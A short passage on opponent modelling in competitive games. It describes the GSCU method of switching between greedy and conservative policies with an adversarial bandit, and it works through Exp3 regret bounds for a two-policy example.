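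An agent can also use its past payoffs to decide when to be cautious. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) presents GSCU, a system for competitive games. GSCU has a greedy policy, which responds to a posterior over the opponent's latent vector, and a fixed conservative policy. It chooses between them with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns from the payoff of each choice and requires no assumptions about how the opponent behaves. Fu and colleagues report that switching in this way has better theoretical regret than using either policy alone.

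This approach needs no test of fit because it measures directly whether acting on the inferred type increases the payoff. A bandit algorithm choosing for Bob between decoding with his leading code and always passing would eventually favour decoding, which is the better choice even though the code is wrong. But learning from payoffs alone is slow. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, guarantees a regret of at most about 3.1√T over T choices between two policies, with payoffs from 0 to 1. This bound is about 12 out of a possible 16 after 16 choices, and about 98 out of a possible 1,000 after 1,000.
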